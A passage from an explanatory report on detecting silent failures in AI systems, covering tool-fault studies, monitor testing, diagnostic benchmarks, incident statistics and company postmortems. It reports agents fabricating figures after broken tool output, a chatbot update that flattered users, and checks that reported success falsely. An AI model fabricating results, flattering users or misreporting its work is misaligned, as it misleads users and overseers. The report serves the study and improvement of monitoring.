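|---|---|---|
| Slow or missing model | Delay or block the provider's replies | Do customers get a message, and does the backup start? |
| Malformed tool output | Return an order with no delivery date | Does the agent ask for help or invent a date? |
| Plausible but wrong document | Replace the returns policy with an old one that allowed 60 days | Does any monitor react to the extra refunds? |
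| Fallback model that behaves differently | Send test conversations to the backup model | Does it make the same decisions as the usual one? |

The last two are easy to test badly. If engineers check only that replies keep coming after the usual model becomes unavailable, the backup model will pass even if it grants twice as many late refunds as the usual model did.

Longer tasks are also more likely to encounter a fault. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators*, each tool step has its own chance of a fault. At 10% per step, a two-step refund has a 19% chance of at least one fault, and a ten-step task has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10).

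### How agents respond to broken tools

Agents are much more likely to treat a faulty result as a problem when the tool reports an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, and 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60% too high or too low. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the tool had worked, so some of that 58.8% may reflect habitual caution.

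Instructing the model to check every result made no measurable difference. Kraishan tested this only on Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without its thinking mode, but such an instruction is the first remedy most developers would think of.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked at what the agents finally told the user. They gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or said that the data was unavailable. These are the results for four of the faults:

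| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750, and no error appeared anywhere.

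The 38.3% figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. This happened, for example, when the tool had only one row to return.

A model's success rate was a poor guide to how it failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 recovered about equally often (62.9% and 67.6%), but Claude Haiku fabricated answers in 19.0% of its runs, while DeepSeek did so in 5.5%.

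Kaynar and colleagues then added a supervisor, in which a stronger model watched for trouble after an error and ordinary code checked whether the figures in the final answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version had asked a model whether each answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The code in the later version compares answers with the tools' output, so it can't detect on its own that half the rows are missing from that output.

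The two studies' findings about reasoning seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues graded the agents' final answers and found that fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points when they stopped the agents from reasoning in writing. Kraishan recorded whether agents treated a faulty result as a problem, and found that reasoning models did so 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and recovered no more often. Written reasoning may prevent some false answers, but Kraishan's results give no reason to assume that the "reasoning" version of a product is safer.

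### Do larger models cope better?

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public projects that connect tools through MCP. They compared two sizes of the same open model in three agent frameworks. The faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than the one with 20 billion. It also finished slightly fewer tasks (91.1% against 95.6%), though that difference could be due to chance.

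The test was harsh because about 91% of the injected faults were permanent. Permanent faults were so common because people are more likely to report a fault that keeps coming back than one that disappears on the second try. Some good scores were also misleading. In 17 of the 450 runs with faults enabled, the agent called no tools and still produced an answer that the AI grader rated plausible.

Training can help agents recover, at least from explicit errors. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a 2025 system whose developers trained agents on examples of failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. These experiments mostly used small or older models, so the best models of late 2026 may make fewer mistakes, though none of the experiments shows how many fewer.

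### Confirming that a repair works

Agents' behaviour varies between runs, so an engineer who runs a task once with a fault and once without might blame the fault for differences that would have appeared anyway. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, the agent ended in the same state as a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

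*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a real agent run and replays it with one tool result changed. The agent gets stored results while its calls match the recording, and uses the live tools again once it does something new. A developer can then add a safeguard and test it against the same fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 such scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. The agents usually failed by confidently using a wrong tool result, and rarely by crashing.

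### Testing the monitors themselves

If a monitor for late refunds reports none, there may have been none, or the monitor may be broken. The shop can find out by having an employee return a working test item 45 days after delivery and making sure the refund goes through. If no alert reaches the engineer on duty, the monitor may be reading the wrong field, the telemetry may never have arrived, or the alert may be going to someone who has left the company.

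*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how a deliberately introduced fault exposed another that had lasted for months. Wu runs a personal assistant built from AI agents, with 827 automatic checks on whether the system follows its own rules. The program that ran the checks looked for each one's code in a particular field of a file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program found nothing, ran empty code, which produced no error, and recorded a pass.

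Wu wrote a new check and deliberately broke the rule it was supposed to guard, but the check still passed. Wu now tests every new check by breaking its rule, seeing whether the check fails, and then restoring the system. These tests have also exposed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

The shop can test its human reviewers and model graders in a similar way, by adding 20 made-up incorrect refunds to the cases they review. If a reviewer finds 16, she probably catches about four in five mistakes of that kind. If she finds all 20, her true rate could still be as low as 86%, since someone who catches 86% has about a 5% chance of finding all 20 (0.86^20).

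Catching every planted fault means less if the organisation has already adjusted its checks to the test. Wu planted 16 faults, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected weak spots. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu had added new ones for the faults missed the first time.

### Can AI models find a known fault?

Researchers test whether AI models can find the cause of an alert by giving them telemetry from a system with a known fault. Microsoft's AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench let an agent investigate a running test system. OpenRCA supplies saved telemetry from 335 failures in telecom, banking and online shopping systems. Its first scores, from 2025, are outdated because much stronger models have appeared since.

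Three studies show how much the results depend on the models and the test. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested open models that a company could run on its own machines. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, tested general coding agents on the OpenRCA cases. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, compared simple set-ups with agents that other researchers built specifically for diagnosis.

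| Study | Design | Best score | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues, January | 48,000 runs on 300 faults in two systems, with six open models | Right component and fault type among three guesses: 36% on one system, 9% on the other | Settling on an early guess, or repeating steps without progress |
| Huang and colleagues, August | OpenRCA cases, four models in general coding agents | Right first answer: 46.1% | Choosing the largest jump in the data without knowing what is normal for that system |
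| Bi and colleagues, October | 90 faults from eight public collections, six models | Right component as first answer: 88.9% | Fixed procedures that skip the decisive evidence |

The 9% and 89% in the table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a rise over nine months. Riddell and colleagues also required models to identify the type of fault, and their models were much weaker. The 9% comes from part of OpenRCA, where random guessing would score 0.4%. Riddell and colleagues' 48,000 runs cover only 300 distinct faults, each tested about 160 times with different models and settings.

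Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 label the reasoning errors in about 3,000 of the runs. Accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower when a model fixed on its first idea, stalled, picked evidence arbitrarily or ignored later evidence. Removing the traces often improved the results, because when the models had traces they concentrated on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

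Huang and colleagues give an example of the error in their row. An agent asked about a delay blamed a network error counter because it had jumped the most, but that counter was always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose reading had changed less but was normally close to zero. Notes from earlier incidents on the same system helped agents avoid such mistakes, raising the average score across four models and two sets of cases from 36.1% to 59.0%.

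### Simple and hand-built diagnostic agents

In their simple set-ups, Bi and colleagues either gave a model the data and let it decide how to investigate, or sent it a package of evidence in a single call. With three mid-priced models, the first component named was the right one in 65–77% of cases, compared with 16–53% for the specially built agents and 6–39% for statistical methods without a language model.

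One case shows how a fixed procedure can fail. An online shop's inventory service stopped accepting connections. It logged no errors because no requests reached it, but the shopping cart service logged refused connections 609 times, up from 43. The simple set-ups found those log lines and identified the inventory service as the cause. A specially built agent followed a procedure with no step for reading logs and identified the cart service instead. One statistical method checked only for increases, so it ranked the sharp drop in the inventory service's request count second to last out of 373 measurements.

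The comparison put that specially built agent at some disadvantage. Its creators' alerts had included the type of fault, which determined the procedure the agent followed. Bi and colleagues left the fault type out of their alerts because it would have revealed part of the answer.

GPT-6.1 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex program, got the best score, at a cost of about 26 cents and in under five minutes per case. A cheaper model in the same program scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three attempts at the same 90 cases, so a single run of a weak model gives little evidence about which method is better.

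Agents can also reach the right answer with a wrong explanation. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 diagnostic runs and found that agents were better at identifying the affected services than at working out how the fault had spread between them. They cite a similar gap in OpenRCA 2.0, where agents scored 76.0% for naming a correct service and 61.5% for following a verified path from it. An engineer who acts on the wrong path may restart the right service but fail to fix the connection that spread the fault.

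Faults in an AI model's own replies may be harder to diagnose. The paper *agentchaos sdk* (2026), which describes a tool that corrupts these replies, reports that cutting them short did more harm than some faults that look more severe, because the damage spread silently. Only 4.3% of attempts to diagnose this fault succeeded.

### Faults that nobody thought to inject

A test can include only the faults that somebody thought of. Wu reviewed 15 past incidents and found that the automatic checks had failed to prevent 12 of them because no check covered that kind of problem. Deliberately breaking the rules that the existing checks enforce would not have revealed those gaps.

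Injected faults are also tidier than real ones. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems for running online services in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. They argue that tests with injected faults can show which method is more accurate but not how a method will behave in natural failures. Of the 22 systems they audited, only two could make changes themselves, and no controlled comparison had measured the outcomes of either in live use.

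Bi and colleagues removed cases with several faults, cases with no visible evidence of the fault, and cases where something was wrong before the fault was introduced. This makes the scoring fair, but engineers responding to real incidents can't discard the unclear ones.

The diagnostic studies also start after someone has detected the failure. Bi and colleagues tell the model when the fault occurred, and Riddell and colleagues supply alerts that all come from a single fault. If a company's monitors detect only 30% of its failures, a model that correctly diagnoses 89% of those will find the cause of about 27% of all failures.

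The kettle refund would not have qualified for Bi and colleagues' test because the agent had misread the returns policy since its first day, so there was no normal period to compare with. The shop could have found the mistake before launch if an employee had tried to return a working kettle after four months, but nobody thought to try it.

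## How often do automatic monitors notice failures before people do?

Incident records usually show whether a monitor or a person reported a failure first. Researchers have counted this in two sets of records from Microsoft and one from a single personal assistant. The share of incidents that people reported first ranged from a quarter to about 70%. It varied mainly because the researchers selected incidents differently.

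### Microsoft's records from 2020 to 2024

Chen and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with an equal number from its other cloud services. The incidents were from June 2020 to February 2024, and engineers had already mitigated or resolved them. The researchers counted an incident as generative AI if it belonged to a service such as Azure OpenAI or had a word like "GPT" in its title.

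| | Generative AI | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (unit not disclosed) | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

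The AI services' monitors left more incidents for people to report and also raised more false alarms, so the thresholds engineers set probably don't fully explain the gap.

False alarms hardly affect the comparison. Of 1,000 generative AI incidents, people reported 383 (38%) and monitors reported 617. When false alarms are excluded, people reported 358 (39%) and monitors reported 549.

Chen and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Many of the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones designed for other kinds of cloud service. And users were often the ones to report bad results that came without an error.

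Newness could explain the whole gap only if the unfinished services were very poorly monitored. Suppose people reported 13.7% of incidents in the finished AI services, as they did in other cloud services, and finished and unfinished services had the same average number of incidents. People would then have to report about 67% of incidents in the unfinished services to produce the overall 38.3%. Chen and colleagues don't give separate figures for finished and unfinished services, so we can't check this.

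Bad results aren't enough to explain the gap either. They made up 14.5% of the severe incidents. If they also made up 14.5% of all incidents, and people reported every incident involving bad results, people would still have reported 28% of the other incidents.

Each monitor that reported anything accounted for, on average, about four incidents in the AI services and 1.3 elsewhere. This difference is harder to interpret, because the AI services may have had too few kinds of monitor or the same faults may have kept recurring.

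Chen and colleagues found that incidents in the AI services took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate on average, although their paper also gives the ratio as 1.83. Incidents that people reported took longer than those that monitors reported, partly because a monitor's ticket often links to instructions for fixing the problem. Monitors may also catch the easier faults. But the AI incidents took longer even among incidents with the same severity, the same kind of reporter or the same kind of fix, so late detection can't be the only cause.

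These records end in February 2024, less than a year after the release of GPT-4, when the monthly number of incidents rose almost tenfold. They are historical evidence of how one company's monitoring performed while its product was new and growing fast.

### 156 severe incidents in 2025

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu studied all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. In 115 of them (74%), an automatic alert came before any customer's report.

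| Cause | Incidents | Common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 (60%) | Timeouts, exhausted computing resources |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Wrong deployment templates, faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or incorrect request headers |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Problems during the rollout of a new version |

In 75 incidents, engineers only watched, for example because the fault cleared by itself. They changed code or settings in 44, added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14, rerouted traffic in seven and deleted a deployment in one. In April, a quarter of the incidents lasted more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and in May a quarter lasted more than 49. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the increase to fixes engineers had to make by hand.

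The rise from 62% to 74% between the two studies doesn't show that Microsoft's monitors improved, because the later study covers one platform and only severe incidents, while the earlier one covers many services and every level of severity. The later study also has no comparison group of ordinary cloud services.

The type of failure matters even more. All 156 incidents produced an error code, most often 500, the general code for a server fault. About a quarter had no alert before a customer complained, even though a monitor that counts errors should be good at catching such incidents. The kettle refund produced no error code, so the 74% doesn't measure how often monitors catch mistakes like it.

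Inference engines also have faults that produce no error code. *Ekka* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing such faults, draws on 90 of them from the public bug reports of two popular open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang. It found the reports by searching for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage". Because the faults come from bug reports, they include only those that somebody noticed.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, argues that silent failures are under-represented in bug reports and postmortems because most organisations have no means of detecting them. It gives the example of a bug that made a chatbot drift from its assigned persona only when many requests arrived at once. The developers found it because their stress test measured how closely the replies kept to the persona. The example illustrates how a team can miss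 a fault, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many are missed.

### One assistant and 22 silent failures

Wu (not the Wu who co-authored the Microsoft study) looked only at silent failures in one system, the personal assistant with the 67 empty checks. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends its owner summaries through WhatsApp and Discord. It has 827 rule checks and 4,286 software tests.

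Wu wrote full postmortems for 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026, each of which had affected the live system and gone undetected for some time. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of them, for example by noticing that a summary looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and has kept finding more failures this way than the automatic checks have.

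The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant had saved some notes in `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file that the underlying software reserved for its own use. Because the file was no longer empty, the software instructed the model to send a short acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. The model answered every message with this acknowledgement, and another program removed it before it reached the user. The user therefore received nothing, even though every part worked as its programmers intended.

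In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because the operating system was blocking the backup program's access to an external disk. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the real one in the operating system's log.

In Wu's review of 15 of these incidents, the rule checks that existed before each one would have fully caught none and given a partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would block 13 of the 15, counting any incident where they block at least half of the problem. Writing a check is also much easier once the failure is known, so this result is better evidence that the assistant won't repeat its old failures than that the checks will catch new ones.

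The 70% needs even more caution. Wu describes the shares as qualitative, and a less attentive owner might have found far fewer of the failures. Wu and an AI model, Claude, ran the system together, wrote the postmortems and sorted the incidents into types, and no independent person checked their judgements. Most importantly, the count excluded anything the tests caught before it became a silent failure, which almost guaranteed the tests' score of roughly zero.

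### How an error message became a news analysis

In four of the 22 incidents, the assistant turned a fault into a believable false statement. One began with a single malformed character:

1. Every night, a job sent about 290 saved notes to a model in batches and asked it to pick out interesting signals. One note contained a character that made the program stop halfway through writing a request.
2. The program that received the incomplete request rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
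3. A logging function printed this message to the same output stream as the model's results. The next program saved everything in that stream, so the error messages went into the list of signals.
4. A second call to a model asked it to find connections among the signals. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as part of a routine digest.

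There was no such crisis; the real break-in at Hugging Face came later, in July. A monitor that counted rejected requests could have caught the fault at step 2. By step 5 the job had finished and the digest had gone out looking like any other, so only a reader who doubted it could have noticed.

Wu's most important repair was adding `>&2` to the logging command. This sends error messages to a separate stream, where the next program can't mistake them for results. Wu also instructed the models not to invent facts, but treats this as the last line of defence, because the model had done what it was asked with the text it received.

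### Can software do the reading?

If people find most silent failures by reading the output, a program that does the same might find them sooner. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to build one. Five fixed rules, each based on a past incident, search the assistant's output for signs of failure, such as error codes in a news summary. If a rule fires, a model reads the text and must support any problem it reports with an exact quotation.

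The fixed rules caught all six test examples of known problems and wrongly flagged none of four good texts. They missed all four examples of problems they weren't designed for. Four is a small sample, since a reader that catches half of all new problems would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. But the result agrees with Wu's earlier finding that checks mainly prevent repeats of past problems.

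Most silent failures also leave no text for the program to read. Of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, 16 left no such text, and the program could cover five partly and only three fully. People can still notice some of the failures it misses, because someone who expects an analysis every morning will wonder why it hasn't come.

The program then ran for 12 days with alerts enabled and raised none. As decided beforehand for such a result, Wu reports the precision (the share of alerts that are correct) as undefined instead of claiming no false alarms. By 5 October, another 56 days had passed without an alert. During that time, Wu read a nightly summary and noticed two errors that the program had missed. The summary contained an invented label for a source's reliability, and it overrated a social media post. Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

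The program had failures too, and Wu lists ten up to early August. On the first day its verdicts were supposed to affect the assistant's quality scores, they had no effect, although the report said they did. For about two months, its tests had been adding invented failures to the live records.

### Public collections of incidents

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a broader but weaker estimate, based on 36 incidents collected from court documents, regulators, company postmortems, academic papers and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitor had raised an alert, and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detect was two hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for failures in how an organisation evaluated its system.

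All five evaluation failures were silent by definition, because the measurement itself had failed. Without them, the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj every time, but that agreement covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. Some cases don't involve AI, such as the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999. Cases that end up in court are also more likely than most to have gone unnoticed for a long time.

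*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 public records of events involving AI agents. People or organisations suffered real harm in 24% of the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent had acted. The other cases were mostly researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed weaknesses. The share of cases with real harm depends heavily on who publishes, and rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this share as a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

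### Why these shares are not detection rates

A failure rate requires the number of times that systems ran. A detection rate requires the number of times that they failed, including the failures that nobody noticed. If monitors notice M failures first, people notice P first and U remain unnoticed, then

share that monitors noticed first = M ÷ (M + P)

detection rate = M ÷ (M + P + U).

Incident records contain M and P but not U. Microsoft's earlier records, for example, contained 549 genuine reports from monitors for every 358 from people:

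| Unnoticed failures | Share that monitors noticed first | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 61% |
| 500 | 61% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 9% |

The records would look the same in all three cases.

The monitors' share can fall when an organisation gets better at finding failures. Suppose the shop's monitors find 60 failures in a year and customers report 20, so the monitors' share is 75%. The next year the shop hires someone to read conversations, and she finds 40 more. The monitors' share drops to 50%, although they work as well as before. If nobody read the conversations and no customer complained, the share would be 100%. A similar effect could explain part of the gap between Microsoft's AI services and its other services, because someone who reads a chatbot's reply can see a fault that a customer storing files would not.

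Each study also leaves out different failures:

| Study | Incidents without a monitor's alert first | Failures it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 38% | Those that nobody entered in Microsoft's system |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 26% | The same, and anything less than severe |
| Wu, June 2026 | All, by selection; a person reading the output found about 70% | Those that monitors caught at once, and those still silent |
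| Bajaj | 53% | Those that never became public |

On 28 September 2026, Wu discovered that two jobs had been saving empty notes for about five months. The program that stored the notes had discarded their contents, printed "recorded" and reported success 327 times. The fault must have begun around the end of April, so it was probably already active but unnoticed when Wu finished counting the 22 incidents and gave 60 days as the longest a failure had stayed silent.

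Statisticians can sometimes estimate the total number of failures, including undetected ones, from two overlapping lists. If people find 50 failures and monitors independently find 60, with 30 on both lists, the monitors seem to catch 60% of failures (30 of the 50 that people found). The total should then be about 100. The two lists contain 80 different failures, so about 20 escaped both.

This works only if the failures that people find are typical of all failures. A mistake like the kettle refund is hard for both monitors and people to notice, so it will rarely be on either list, and the estimate will be too low. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate reports while building their registry, but explain that duplicates can't be used to work out how many events nobody found or disclosed. Their sources overlapped and weren't a random sample.

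*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compares the failures that cloud companies announce with those that users report to an outage website, and finds little overlap. Amazon's cloud service announced four major failures in the data, but only two matched users' reports. The researchers suspect that companies and users define failure differently.

### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have more reason than most organisations to look for failures that raise no error, since a wrong measurement can affect a patient's treatment. In many hospitals, a specialist also sees the AI's result before anyone acts on it.

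*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 AI programs it built for its own radiologists. The programs process over 10,000 sets of images a week, for tasks such as outlining a kidney or measuring a liver. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results. Staff now check how often each program ran in the past week. In two cases the count had fallen to zero. In one of them, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the program.

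This check works well for programs that run often. The two that stopped normally ran about 30 times a week, so an empty week was almost certainly a fault. Some of the clinic's other programs run only about four times a week. If their runs are independent, each will have an empty week by chance about once a year (e^−4, or 1.8% of weeks).

Run counts also don't measure whether results are right. Cook and colleagues distinguish technical failures, in which a program produces no result, from algorithmic failures, in which it finishes normally but gives a wrong result, such as an outline of the wrong area. Automatic alerts cover technical failures, but a person has to find the algorithmic ones and usually reports them on a support ticket.

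Sometimes people notice failures but need combined data to find the cause. Specialists reported that a program for outlining arteries in the head and neck kept failing, so a typical case took them 44 minutes instead of 19. Each failure looked different until the annual review compared them all and found that the program couldn't handle the very large, finely sliced images from a new type of scanner.

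Cook and colleagues don't report what share of wrong results anyone caught. They may have the data to estimate it for three of the programs, because the clinic keeps the specialists' corrected outlines and can compare them with the originals.

Few hospitals seem to monitor their AI systems closely. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions or research groups used improvised methods. One medical informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study, notes that only a few recent reports describe monitoring systems in use. Much of the other work it cites develops methods for detecting drift.

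Failures are harder to detect when no specialist sees the result. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers whether British hospitals could let AI clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. Waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, because people rarely report problems with medical devices. The paper suggests that radiologists could re-read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal.

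Checking a random sample of cases can help estimate how many failures nobody noticed. Suppose a shop makes 6,000 refunds in a month, and its monitors and customers together find 20 that were wrong, 12 of them through monitors. Staff then check a random 600 of the remaining 5,980 and find six more. That suggests about 60 unnoticed mistakes in total, so the monitors caught about 12 of 80, or 15%. With only six mistakes in the sample, the number of unnoticed ones could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 130, which puts the detection rate between 8% and 29%. Even this rough estimate is more informative than the shop's incident records, which would show monitors catching 12 of 20 mistakes, or 60%.

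## Why did AI companies' monitoring miss declines in quality?

At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about one in ten requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail. Anthropic announced an investigation six minutes later, according to *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), a notice on its status page.

A monitor can count failed requests because they return errors. Companies have been much slower to react when their models kept answering but gave worse answers. In April 2025, OpenAI took three days to start undoing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Anthropic took up to six weeks to repair faults affecting its Claude models later that year, and up to five weeks to reverse harmful changes to its coding agent in 2026. Both companies published postmortems that explain part of the delays.

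### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their replies with reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour replies that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans.

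Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company went with the good results over a few people's impressions and released the update.

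OpenAI's trial with users was badly suited to detecting flattery, because it measured approval and flattery wins approval. The trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the model's training, so flattery that earned undeserved approval in training could earn it again in the trial. A larger trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

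OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, then watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Engineers changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but employees gave the New York Times a different account. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone called it too sycophantic before release, but managers approved the release because users in the trial came back more often. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

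Users may also have been exposed to sycophancy for longer than three days. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was getting emails by March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The version that OpenAI restored in April also had sycophancy problems, which a comparison between the old and new versions could easily miss.

### Three faults in running Claude

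In August 2025 Anthropic's models began to give worse answers because of faults in the systems that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete on most platforms by 16 September |
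| Wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious mistakes in code | Rolled back by 2 September |
| Fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes ruled out the most likely next token | Rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault then appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

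The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

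Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, it may notice and correct a faulty line of code, so it still passes the test, but the user waits longer. The evaluations were also noisy, and a fault that affects few requests barely changes the average score. Suppose correctly routed requests get good answers 80% of the time and misrouted ones 40%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls by about 0.3 percentage points, which by the usual sample-size formula takes about 246,000 graded answers per version to detect. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 6.4 points, which takes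 about 680 answers per version.

Evaluations can catch a routing error only if they test answers from the live system, because a test that always reaches a correctly configured server can't detect that some customers' requests go to a misconfigured one. Anthropic ran regular evaluations, but it promised to run them continuously in production only after the decline in quality.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce the faults.

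Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. Such a change isn't supposed to affect what a model writes. The company had deployed two other faulty changes a few days earlier, and each caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to match them with its recent changes.

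### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 decline came from the Claude Code product. Other companies' programs that called the models directly were unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company had made three changes, all meant as improvements:

| Change | Dates | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
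| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies | Worse code |

Anthropic detected the decline caused by the lower default but misjudged how much users would mind. Its tests before the change had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it told users about the new setting in an in-product message. Users soon complained. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default.

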